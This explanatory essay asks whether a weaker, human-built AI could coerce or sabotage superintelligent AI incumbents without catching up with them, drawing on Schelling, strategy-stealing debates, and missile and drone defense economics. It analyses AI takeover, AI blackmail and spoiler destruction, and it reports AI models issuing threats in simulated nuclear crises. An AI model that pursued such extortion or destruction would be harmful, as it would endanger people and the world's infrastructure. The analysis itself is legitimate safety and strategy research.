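# Could a weaker, human-built AI threaten superintelligent incumbents without catching up with them?

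## What does it mean to threaten without catching up?

Suppose that AI systems far above human ability hold 99.9% of the world's computing power and most of its industry and weapons. A group of humans obtains the remaining 0.1% and uses it to train a new AI system. The new system may well be smarter than its builders, but it is much weaker than the systems already in charge and has no prospect of catching up. Could it still threaten them? Writers on war and computer security give some reason to think so, because destroying something often takes far fewer resources than protecting it. The opposing view is that systems with a thousand times the resources and better judgement would foresee the attempt and stop it.

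A thousandth of the world's computing power is still a lot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip often used as a unit of computing power, by the end of 2025. A thousandth of that is 20,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that a developer with a million could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, so 20,000 would be enough for roughly one. The total stock tripled in 2025, and after two more such years a thousandth of it would be 180,000 chips, well above the roughly 103,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Better training methods would let a group with this share do more with the same hardware, but the systems that held the rest of the computing power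 might take its chips away.

Nothing like this has happened. Human companies own the world's AI chips, and ownership is spread out. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, rented most of their share. The evidence is therefore all indirect, drawn from mathematical models, weak states that confronted strong ones, computer security, and experiments on existing AI systems. None of these involves a gap in general intelligence as large as the one supposed here, so their lessons apply only to the extent that the gap turns out not to matter.

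### Ability, possessions and the cost of attack

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) emphasizes breadth, defining a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains.

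Both definitions cover only ability, but the case above also involves resources. Here, incumbents are AI systems far above human ability that already hold most computing power, industry and force. A newcomer is a weaker AI system that humans build later. It catches up if it roughly equals the incumbents in ability or resources.

The remaining term comes from the study of war. The offense-defense balance is, in the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders". Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, turned this into a quantity. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can then expect. Fix some level of success, S\*, and find the smallest A that reaches it. The measure is

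R = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}

and a larger R means an easier attack. A technology is offense-dominant if R is well above one, so that an attack costs much less than the defense that would stop it.

The formula gives a first estimate of what the newcomer in the opening case would need, if computing power is used as a crude stand-in for investment. If the incumbents set aside 1% of their computing power for protection and the newcomer spends all of its own on the attack, defense outspends attack by about ten to one, and the attack reaches the chosen level of success if R is at least ten. If the incumbents set aside 10%, R has to be about a hundred, and if they give up all other work, it has to be 999. The R the newcomer needs therefore depends on how much the incumbents are willing to divert, which could be a small part of what they own. The estimate could be too favorable or too unfavorable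 to the newcomer, because a chip presumably does more when used by a more able system, and because R is itself a function of D. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main point is that R shifts as spending rises.

R also depends on what counts as success. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) calls a situation offense-dominant when conquest is fairly easy, and adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending. The newcomer's prospects look hopeless if success means conquest, but less so if it only has to break something.

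### Taking over, extracting concessions, spoiling

A newcomer might try to replace the incumbents. It might make a threat, meaning a promise of harm unless they give it what it wants. Or it might commit a spoiler action, which destroys something others value without gaining it for the actor. This division follows *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), in which Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, separated taking what one wants from making someone give it, and both from plain destruction.

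To take over, a weaker AI must first catch up with the incumbents. Schelling wrote that the strength needed for forcible action depends on how much the opponent has. That a takeover requires catching up is partly true by definition, since a newcomer that ends up with most of the world's computing power and force has caught up by then, however small it began. It could catch up by growing or by crippling the incumbents until they are no stronger than it is.

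Schelling observed that opposing strengths may cancel each other, but one side's power to hurt is typically not reduced by the other's power to hurt in return. If the newcomer can ruin something the incumbents need, they cannot restore it by destroying the newcomer afterwards. The prospect of retaliation may well make the newcomer reluctant to strike, and Schelling accepted that willingness and credibility depend on what the adversary can do in reply. He also thought that being able to hurt an enemy without first winning was fairly new in major wars. Through most of history, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the people behind it. With nuclear weapons, "victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy." The newcomer can therefore threaten the incumbents without catching up only if it has some means of harm that gets past their defenses.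 Those means need not be nuclear. *Posing Problems without Catching Up* (Christensen, 2001) makes a version of this argument about China and the United States.

Spoiling requires even less, because the newcomer doesn't have to persuade anyone. The term comes from research on civil wars, where Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) applied it to leaders and parties who use violence to undermine a peace they believe threatens their power, worldview or interests. Here it covers any destruction of this kind, whether or not there is a negotiation to wreck. Schelling pointed out that inflicting harm gains nothing directly and that, apart from sport or revenge, its only purpose is to influence someone. But a newcomer might still spoil because its builders prefer ruin to continued rule by the incumbents, because the incumbents' plans would defeat its own goals, or because it is carrying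 out a threat that failed.

Spoiler actions vary enormously in how far their damage spreads. Some damage is contained, as when the destruction of one data center leaves the others running, and a newcomer that can do only this is a nuisance. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* discusses hazards at the other extreme, including self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a speculative collapse of the physical vacuum that would spread outward from wherever it began. If such things are possible, any one of many thousands of independent actors could end a civilization that spans a galaxy, and their relative strength would hardly matter. The difficult cases lie between these extremes.

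### What has to be true

A newcomer that gives up on ruling does not need parity, but it needs several other things, and it needs all of them together.

1. Humans can build and arm the newcomer before the incumbents stop them. Training takes chips, electricity and time, and a trained system still needs some way to do harm. A weapon that the other side can destroy first is no safeguard; of two gunfighters who can each kill the other, Schelling remarked, only the slower dies.

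2. Damage is cheap compared with protection. Schelling's own illustration, from the preface that the blog Isegoria reprints in *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), is a house that takes years of labor to build and that anyone with a box of matches can burn down in an hour. Whether the things incumbents depend on resemble the house is an empirical matter.

3. Some weakness is still open when the newcomer acts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains the standard reasoning: an adversary needs one overlooked vulnerability, while defenders have to deal with every one. That holds for human defenders who are always behind with their repairs. An attack can be cheap in principle and still fail because somebody closed that particular hole last year.

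4. The incumbents have something to lose, and the newcomer can reach it. Coercion works on a driver who values his car or his limbs; the threat of pure damage, Schelling wrote, "will not work against an unmanned vehicle." AI incumbents are unmanned in the literal sense. They would be open to threats only so far as they have aims, and need hardware, energy or time to pursue them.

5. The damage, or the threat of it, changes what the incumbents do. A spoiler action has to be large enough to upset their plans. A threat has to leave them better off if they yield, and they have to know what the newcomer demands and believe that compliance will avert the harm. This makes threats riskier than spoiling in one respect, because a newcomer that announces itself invites the incumbents to strike first, whereas a spoiler can stay hidden until it acts.

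Since all five must hold, moderate doubt about each can make the whole set unlikely. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. If just one of those chances were 5% instead, the total would fall to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an opponent of the argument should look for one of the five that is very unlikely to hold.

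### Why the incumbents might not worry

A large enough lead in ability lets the incumbents break at least one of the conditions, which is all they need, and on the opposing view they can do it without giving up much. They could prevent a newcomer from being built or armed, for instance by tracking every large stock of chips. They could harden targets to resist or survive an attack. They could also use their head start, the time between their first having an ability and weaker builders having it too, to find and repair the weaknesses that a newcomer would later look for. If all that failed, they could take the loss and refuse to bargain.

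Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an AI system's success in seizing power depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own capability, and that a future world would probably be much better at detecting, constraining and resisting such attempts than the world of 2021 was. Carlsmith was thinking mainly of human defenders with AI help, and superintelligent incumbents would be far more formidable. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion and cyberattack also favor the defender once spending is high. In these models, the attacker benefits at first from gaps in the defense, but beyond a certain level of investment the defender can close them all. Incumbents who own 99.9% of everything are well placed to reach that level.

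Paul Christiano gave the boldest estimate of how few resources protection would take, in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity much lower than one in a billion. He gave no calculation, but even if his resource estimate were a million times too low, protection would still take much less than a millionth of the civilization's resources.

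The two sides disagree about whether superior ability always protects the incumbents. In some fields it may not. Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a very capable model of proteins may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. The two sides also disagree about how much repeated attempts add to the danger. If each newcomer had a 1% chance of success and a hundred of them tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. Stone is pessimistic about a galactic civilization because risks accumulate in this way. But the attempts would not be independent, since incumbents that survived the first would guard more closely against the second, and they seem unlikely to allow anything like a hundred.

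### The position of humans

Humans have a stake in the answer whichever side they favor, because only they can build a newcomer. Dangerous newcomers would give the incumbents a reason to restrict the people who could build them, while harmless ones would not. Soares listed humanity's ability to build a second superintelligence among the reasons an indifferent AI would kill everyone.

The same danger might instead give humans something to bargain with. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) presents an economic model that starts with humans able to impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence, then weakens their position step by step. Its premise is that a vast disparity in strength does not guarantee catastrophe, even when the AI does not consider human interests. A newcomer could conceivably provide such a sanction, but only once it exists and has the means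 to do harm. The incumbents have reason to act against its builders earlier, as soon as building it looks possible. In the meantime, humans would risk being treated as a threat before they could use the newcomer to bargain.

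## Why might a weak party gain by threatening destruction?

A party with few resources normally gets little, because a richer party can do the same things on a larger scale. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to AI. Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems whose goals differ from ours control 1%. If humans can copy whatever those systems do to gain influence, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The same argument suggests that a human-built newcomer with few resources would gain little influence against richer AI incumbents. But the argument has a gap, because copying is a poor response to a threat of destruction.

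### Copying the minority

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose a minority contains 1/k of the players. The majority can split into k − 1 groups of the minority's size, each of which independently picks its actions by the minority's own rule. By symmetry, all k groups then expect the same share. The minority can therefore expect at most 1/k, which leaves at least (k − 1)/k for the majority.

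With k = 100, this gives Christiano's 99%. Against a newcomer with 0.1% of resources, the incumbents would form 999 groups and expect 99.9%. Each group acts alone, so the incumbents would not need to coordinate any better than the newcomer does. The minority is not guaranteed even its proportional share. Taylor constructed a game that rewards only those who choose the most popular action, so a majority that picks one action at random and sticks to it takes almost everything.

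Christiano explained in the comments on his post that the majority can use whatever procedure the minority used to find its strategy, so it doesn't have to watch the minority and imitate it. He thought the most likely obstacle for humans was that they might not know how to build capable AI that works for them. Superintelligent incumbents presumably don't have this problem and can work out any plan that a weaker system can, so in this respect the assumption fits them better than it fits humans.

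Christiano called the assumption a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. Three of them involve destruction: human fragility, bargaining and recklessness.

### Why destruction is hard to copy

Humans need to stay alive, partly so that an AI meant to do what they want can find out what that is. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't need humans alive, so it can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck ecosystems, and humans have no equivalent threat. Christiano considered this a real but manageable liability. In an extreme case, people could wait in cold storage until the danger had passed, though most would hate such a world and he thought it would almost certainly not come to that. He added that the asymmetry may go the other way, because machines rely on complex infrastructure, which could be more or less of a liability than humanity's reliance on ecosystems.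 If it is more, AI incumbents could be the more vulnerable side, because the newcomer, though also a machine, has much less to keep running.

A fragile side can lose a contest that it is otherwise winning. In an example Schelling took from Herodotus, an army besieged the Athenian tyrant Hippias in the Acropolis. Hippias had a strong position and plenty of food and would probably have outlasted the siege, but his enemies captured the defenders' children, and he agreed to leave Attica within five days.

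Bargaining is the failure most relevant to the newcomer. In Christiano's example, a minority with 1% of resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. If both sides end up with nothing when they fail to agree, the majority's 99% gives it no advantage in the negotiation, and an even split is an obvious settlement. The majority could make the same threat, but it would mostly be threatening itself. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, though he added that bargaining failures make this far from obvious. Efficient bargaining would prevent the destruction, but the minority could still get a large share of the resources. Lukas Finnveden's *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* describes the outcome of such threats as unpredictable.

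A reckless minority can gain without making a threat, by taking risks with everybody's future for its own benefit. It owns little of that future, so it has little to lose. Suppose a gamble would double the newcomer's share from 0.1% to 0.2%, with a 1% chance of destroying everything. The newcomer's expected share is 0.198% if it gambles and 0.1% if it doesn't. The incumbents can't do the same, because if each of their 999 groups took an independent gamble of this kind, the chance that anything survived would be about one in 23,000. Christiano nevertheless considered recklessness a minor problem, because deliberate extinction seemed much easier to bring about than accidental extinction.

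Finnveden traced these problems to an assumption in Taylor's proof. Her shares always add up to one, so nothing that a player does can shrink the total. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* shows what can happen without that assumption, in a game with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
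| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, except that the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and neither side runs any risk. Both have the same button, but A gives in because it still gets 2 if B wins, while B gets nothing if A wins. A newcomer that expects nothing from the incumbents' rule resembles B. The incumbents resemble A only if giving in leaves them with a lot, so the newcomer has a reason to ask for 5% rather than everything.

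### What a threat is worth

Some weak parties, but not all, can do enough harm that their opponent would rather yield than suffer it. Schelling cited the Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and frustration to eventually influence British decisions. The Confederacy hoped to devastate enough Union territory to negotiate its independence, but it lacked the capacity.

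A simple calculation shows how much capacity a newcomer would need. Let d be the share of what the incumbents value that an attack would destroy, and let p be the probability that this destruction follows if they refuse to pay. Refusing then costs them p × d on average, so

most they would pay = p × d.

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the incumbents would give up as much as 10% of everything they value. That is ten times the share of a newcomer with 1% of resources, and a hundred times the share of one with 0.1%. If p is one in a million, they would give up at most 0.00005%, which is a two-thousandth of what the 0.1% newcomer already has. With d still at 0.5, p must be above 0.2% for the threat to be worth more to that newcomer than its own resources. That threshold is low for a newcomer with a weapon that might work, but out of reach if superior systems can make its chances as small as Christiano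 suggested in the earlier comment about serious inconvenience from humanity.

The real payment would probably be lower than p × d. If the incumbents can eliminate the newcomer for 1% of their resources, they have no reason to pay it more than 1%. The payment would also be lower if it bought only partial safety. If the chance of destruction is 20% when they refuse and still 10% when they pay, paying removes only ten percentage points of risk, and the most they would pay falls from 10% to roughly 5%. Schelling made the same point about certain death, which may stun a victim but gives him no choice.

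A great deal of physical damage may matter very little by the incumbents' own standards, so d is easy to overestimate. Christiano noted that astronomical events take place over billions of years, while our decisions change the date at which we colonize space by only decades. Suppose the incumbents care mainly about the resources of distant stars, and an attack sets them back 50 years out of a billion. Then d is about 0.00000005, and preventing even a certain attack would hardly be worth a concession. The same attack would matter much more to incumbents with aims for the next few years. To get much out of patient incumbents, the newcomer would have to threaten their survival or their eventual control of those stars.

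Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Dai, defended strategy-stealing on similar grounds. He thought that if alignment were essentially solved, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for people who care about long-run resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai objected that large wars might also destroy a significant part of those resources, and that even the possibility gives some parties a threat that others cannot copy. Both positions imply that threatening contained damage gives little leverage over patient incumbents.

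### Would the incumbents believe it?

The probability p is the chance that the newcomer carries out its threat if the incumbents refuse, multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. A p of 0.2 could mean 50% for the first and 40% for the second. Even a very effective weapon gives the newcomer little bargaining power if the incumbents don't expect it to be used.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in 1959, analyzes threats as a sequence of two choices. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener then chooses whether to punish or accept. Threats are inherently implausible because punishing usually harms the threatener too, and it can't change the victim's decision once the victim has resisted. The newcomer may not survive carrying out its threat.

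Slantchev (2014) argues in *National Security Strategy* that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than its opponent. It is credible if the threatener would prefer to act or has left itself no choice. If the incumbents intend to destroy the newcomer anyway, it loses nothing further by striking, so its threat is easier to believe. They could reduce the danger by letting it survive on tolerable terms, because it would then have something to lose.

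Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be so. Binding may be easier for software than for people, since builders could program the newcomer to strike automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments would help AI agents trust each other but may also let them make credible threats. Such a commitment may be believable only to the extent that no human can intervene, so humans who want a believable threat may have to give up the power to call it off.

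The incumbents would still need evidence that the commitment is real and that the weapon works. Schelling observed that parties often communicate their power to hurt by doing some harm. A nuclear test can show what a bomb does without making later bombs less effective. Providing evidence is a serious problem for threats that depend on secrets. If the newcomer's weapon is a flaw in the incumbents' software, a demonstration might show them what to repair, and an inspection of the newcomer's code might reveal what it knows.

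*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides a little evidence on threats between AI systems. In its simulated nuclear crises, conditional threats failed more often than they succeeded. Those made by Claude, Anthropic's model, led to de-escalation 29% of the time, compared with 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats, about seven times as many as Claude, but its actions matched its words less closely. Opposing models detected this and judged credibility by whether the threatener had shown itself willing to act. The similar success rates suggest that credibility alone does not decide the outcome, although the contests were between systems of roughly comparable ability. A newcomer would usually have no record of carrying out threats, and could build one only by attacking.

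### A policy of never paying

Giving in might also encourage others to make threats. If ten newcomers in turn make the threat from the example above, and the incumbents hand over 10% of what they have left each time, the incumbents end up with about 35%. If they refuse the first newcomer and the other nine then give up, they keep 90% on average. Incumbents with different aims could also threaten one another, with far more destruction than any newcomer could, so an incumbent with a reputation for giving in would lose a great deal.

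It is less clear whether the newcomer cares about its reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes future threats more credible, but making any threat can discourage other agents from cooperating and rule out future trade with the victim. These effects matter most to a party that expects to survive. A newcomer that will not outlive its attack has little reason to punish a refusal in order to make later threats more credible, unless it expects successors to benefit.

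A superintelligent system might be unusually good at refusing threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an artificial general intelligence might change its own goals to resist blackmail better. If others know that it no longer wants to give in, they have much less reason to threaten it. But a rule against blackmail is hard to write, because blackmail is hard to separate from ordinary bargaining. If two people have to split $100, someone who insists on at least $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while someone who asks for $50 seems reasonable, as does a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95. The system would want to refuse the blackmailer and still be free to trade, or to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance.

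Both sides can also lose by standing firm. Two players who each insist on $80 get nothing. Likewise, if the newcomer has committed to attacking when refused and the incumbents have committed to refusing, the attack goes ahead even though both would have preferred a deal. Refusing is the better policy only if the threats it prevents would have done more harm than the attacks it provokes. That is probably true for incumbents with many potential blackmailers, but if a newcomer can destroy everything, refusing it even once could lose them everything.

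Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied a way to limit the damage from threats without refusing every demand. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could instruct his AI agent to care just as much about the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, but Bob suffers no harm if the agent refuses. On 101 test scenarios, both additional training and a three-step procedure made language models treat the two threats much more alike than a simple prompt did. The procedure has the model detect the substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to that. Incumbents could try something similar, though the newcomer would have to believe that they cared about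 the substitute.

### Destruction without a demand

Most of these objections concern the demand, but a spoiler does not make one. It does not need to reveal its weapon to prove a threat is real, and a policy of never giving in to demands does not stop it. A surrogate goal does not help either, because the spoiler wants to cause real damage.

Dai pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to eliminate suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. He thought this was similar to recklessness and fragility, but perhaps worth separating from them.

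The advantage helps only those who want the destruction itself. Schelling wrote that coercion requires that the two sides' interests not be absolutely opposed; if one side's pain were the other's greatest delight, they would simply hurt each other. Builders who hoped for a share of the future get nothing from a spoiler except, perhaps, a more frightening reputation. If some newcomers do prefer ruin, the incumbents may be unable to tell them from those pretending to, and might then take an ordinary threat more seriously. The incumbents might also decide that any newcomer is too dangerous to leave alone.

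Christiano's answer to the whole problem is that a majority can stop the minority instead of just copying it. Rohin Shah wrote in his summary of the post that humans with 99% of resources could coordinate to shut down any unaligned AI systems. Incumbents with 99.9% could do the same to a newcomer, whether it planned to threaten them or just attack.

The reply in the comments is that the majority first has to know the minority exists, and hiding is one of the first things a weak party would think of. Taylor had already noted that spying seems to favor the smaller side. The product p × d also limits the resources the incumbents should be willing to use to find a hidden newcomer, though the search might take more or less than that. If they thought there was a 5% chance that a hidden newcomer could impose the 10% loss in the example, a search certain to find and stop it would be worth up to 0.5%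 of everything they value, or five times the newcomer's entire share.

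## How have weaker states threatened stronger ones?

Around 2001, American scholars were debating whether China would become a "peer competitor" of the United States, meaning a military power of about the same rank. Christensen, then a political scientist at MIT, doubted that it could within the next few decades. He also thought the question mattered less than people supposed, because China could use certain new weapons and tactics to cause the United States serious trouble over Taiwan without coming close to it in overall strength.

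### Why total strength misleads

Comparisons of national totals left out where American forces were and how far they would have to travel. They had to cover the whole world, and Chinese officers had noticed that the 1991 Gulf War drew many American units, especially supply units, out of East Asia. Most of the places where the two countries might fight were close to China and far from the United States, so China might take what it wanted before enough American forces arrived. Participants in the debate also tended to assume that weak states do not openly challenge much stronger ones.

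Weaker states have gone to war with much stronger ones without first catching up. Christensen cites an estimate that Japan's war potential in 1937 was less than a tenth of America's. Japan's leaders seem to have known that a long war was hopeless, but they attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 because they doubted American resolve and thought that waiting would be worse. China was probably even weaker relative to the United States when it sent troops across the Yalu River into Korea in October 1950.

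Japan lost the war and its empire. China did better, driving the American-led forces out of North Korea and fighting them to a stalemate. Christensen also cites research by John Arquilla at the Rand Corporation suggesting that the side that starts a great-power war usually loses it. The record is therefore much better evidence that weak states attack strong ones than that they gain by it. This may not reassure the stronger side much, since the United States had to fight both wars.

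Christensen expected China to coerce its opponents by putting pressure on Taiwan, punishing American or Japanese forces that came to help, and trying to separate the United States from its allies. One writer in the Chinese army's newspaper recommended long-range air attacks, covert sabotage, breaking into computer networks and surprise attacks on warships. The aim was to kill or wound enough Americans to make the rest go home, as many Chinese strategists believed had happened in Somalia in the 1990s. Some of the officials and officers Christensen interviewed thought a small number of casualties would be enough, while others thought it might take as many as 10,000. He considered this belief in American weakness dangerous whether or not it was true, because a state that holds it only needs weapons that can hurt its enemy, which are much easier to get than weapons that can win a war.

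No war over Taiwan has tested the argument. China has also become far more powerful than the state Christensen described. It now has more warships than any other country and many missiles that can reach American bases in the region. It is therefore no longer a good example of a state that threatens a stronger one without catching up, and North Korea is a better one.

### North Korea's missiles and the American shield

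North Korea's economy is very roughly a thousandth the size of America's, which is about how the newcomer's computing power compares with the incumbents' in the opening case. North Korea has nevertheless built nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach American cities. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, concluded that American defenses have little ability to stop one such missile, or ten launched in quick succession, and will probably still have little in 15 years.

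A defender can try to hit the warhead during the 20 to 30 minutes it coasts through space, but decoys and debris may be travelling with it. The defender can instead try to hit the missile in its first three to five minutes, while the engine is still burning. Very few places on the ground or at sea are close enough for that, so planners have turned to interceptors in orbit. These move relative to the ground, so the defender needs hundreds of them to be sure that one is in range when a missile is launched.

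The panel made estimates for two North Korean missiles. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, while the newer, solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
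| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles because all the missiles leave from the same small country within about three minutes. Each missile needs its own interceptor within reach, and the rest of the fleet is over other parts of the world. Taking half a minute to decide more than doubles the fleet needed against the Hwasong-18. AI incumbents would presumably not need that half minute, so the middle column better reflects their position.

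The American Physical Society panel put the initial cost of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each of the ten missiles. North Korea could add another missile for about $20 million, judging by the price of an American one. The panel rounded the ratio of these costs to about 1,000 to one. That would roughly offset the difference in wealth between the two countries, since building an extra missile would take about the same share of North Korea's economy as defending against it would take of the American economy. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure, R would be about 1,000, which is what a newcomer with 0.1% of resources needs against incumbents that spend everything they have on protection.

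The ratio is much less certain than the interceptor counts. It rests on launch prices from 2012, and the panel acknowledged that commercial rockets could cut the total cost by a factor of ten or more. At a ratio of 100 to one, the United States could match each new missile by spending a tenth as much as North Korea, relative to its resources. The counts favor the defense because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the defense doesn't cover Alaska or the northernmost cities of the mainland.

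The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a full shield broadly like Golden Dome, the system President Trump ordered in January 2025, would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space interceptors making up about 60% of that. The design has 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten missiles launched almost together, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The budget office warned that even this would "not be an impenetrable shield". Each satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years, according to the magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. The United States would therefore have to buy the fleet four times over 20 years, for nearly $700 billion, even if North Korea never launched a missile.

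The Pentagon disputes the estimate. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years and that outsiders have priced a system he isn't building. He has also said he will drop space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. The two figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and probably different systems. David Mosher of the budget office told senators that the program first briefed his staff only five days before a hearing in late September (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The program's first aims are fairly modest. By 2028 it is supposed to link existing defenses against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation" (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*).

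Even a small missile attack may be hard to stop. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades without showing that it can stop a single long-range missile under realistic conditions. North Korea, they add, may soon be able to launch 20. If the number of interceptors needed keeps rising in proportion to the number of missiles, stopping 20 Hwasong-18s would take about 32,000. Lamb and Grego also led the physicists' study, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the conclusion of the study's first edition, as Breaking Defense reported in *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

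Missile defense works in some places. Israel's Iron Dome is said to stop 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* quotes this figure but argues that it reveals little about defense against long-range missiles. Short-range rockets are slower and simpler, and they carry ordinary explosives, so a city can survive the ones that get through. A single nuclear warhead might kill a million people. If a defense had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten nuclear missiles, independently, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one got through. North Korea's advantage comes largely from how much one successful strike would destroy. A newcomer whose damage stayed contained would be more like someone firing rockets at Iron Dome.

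North Korea has gained little from its missiles besides safety. The physicists report that many government and outside experts think the missiles' main purpose is to deter other countries from overthrowing the regime. They have probably done that, but North Korea remains poor and under heavy sanctions. A newcomer might likewise find it easier to make the incumbents leave it alone than to make them hand anything over.

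### Cheap drones and costly interceptors

Drones started with a smaller cost advantage than missiles and have since lost much of it. Russia has fired Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones at Ukraine since 2022. Each costs $20,000 to $50,000 by common estimates, while an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. A country that relied on Patriots to stop Shaheds would soon run out of interceptors, even if it still had money.

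Ukraine mostly found cheaper ways to stop Shaheds. It used truck-mounted guns and electronic jamming, and by 2025 it was also using small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If such a drone costs $5,000 and hits half the time, the defender spends $10,000 on average for each Shahed it brings down, which is less than the attacker paid. The original ratio compared a cheap attack with a defense designed for aircraft and ballistic missiles, not with the cheapest defense possible. More capable defenders would presumably have found that cheapest defense sooner.

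Ukraine had fewer shells and aircraft than Russia and used cheap, small drones to make up the difference. Russia copied the tactic, and by the middle of 2025 it was launching several thousand long-range drones a month. The strategy-stealing argument predicts this when a weapon has ordinary military uses, because both sides can build it and the richer one can build more.

Surprise could still let a weaker state do a lot of damage with few resources. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid more than a hundred small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on several airfields. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number closer to 20. Russia no longer builds some of those bombers and cannot easily replace them, but it had other bombers and continued to attack Ukrainian cities from the air.

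### Strikes before the weapon was ready

Stronger states have sometimes avoided these unfavorable exchanges by attacking first. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The raid's effect on Iraq's weapons program is still disputed. Defenders say it closed off Iraq's route to plutonium and that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. Critics say that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt, and that Saddam responded with a larger secret program to enrich uranium. Foreign intelligence services missed much of that program, which ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with unusually wide powers.

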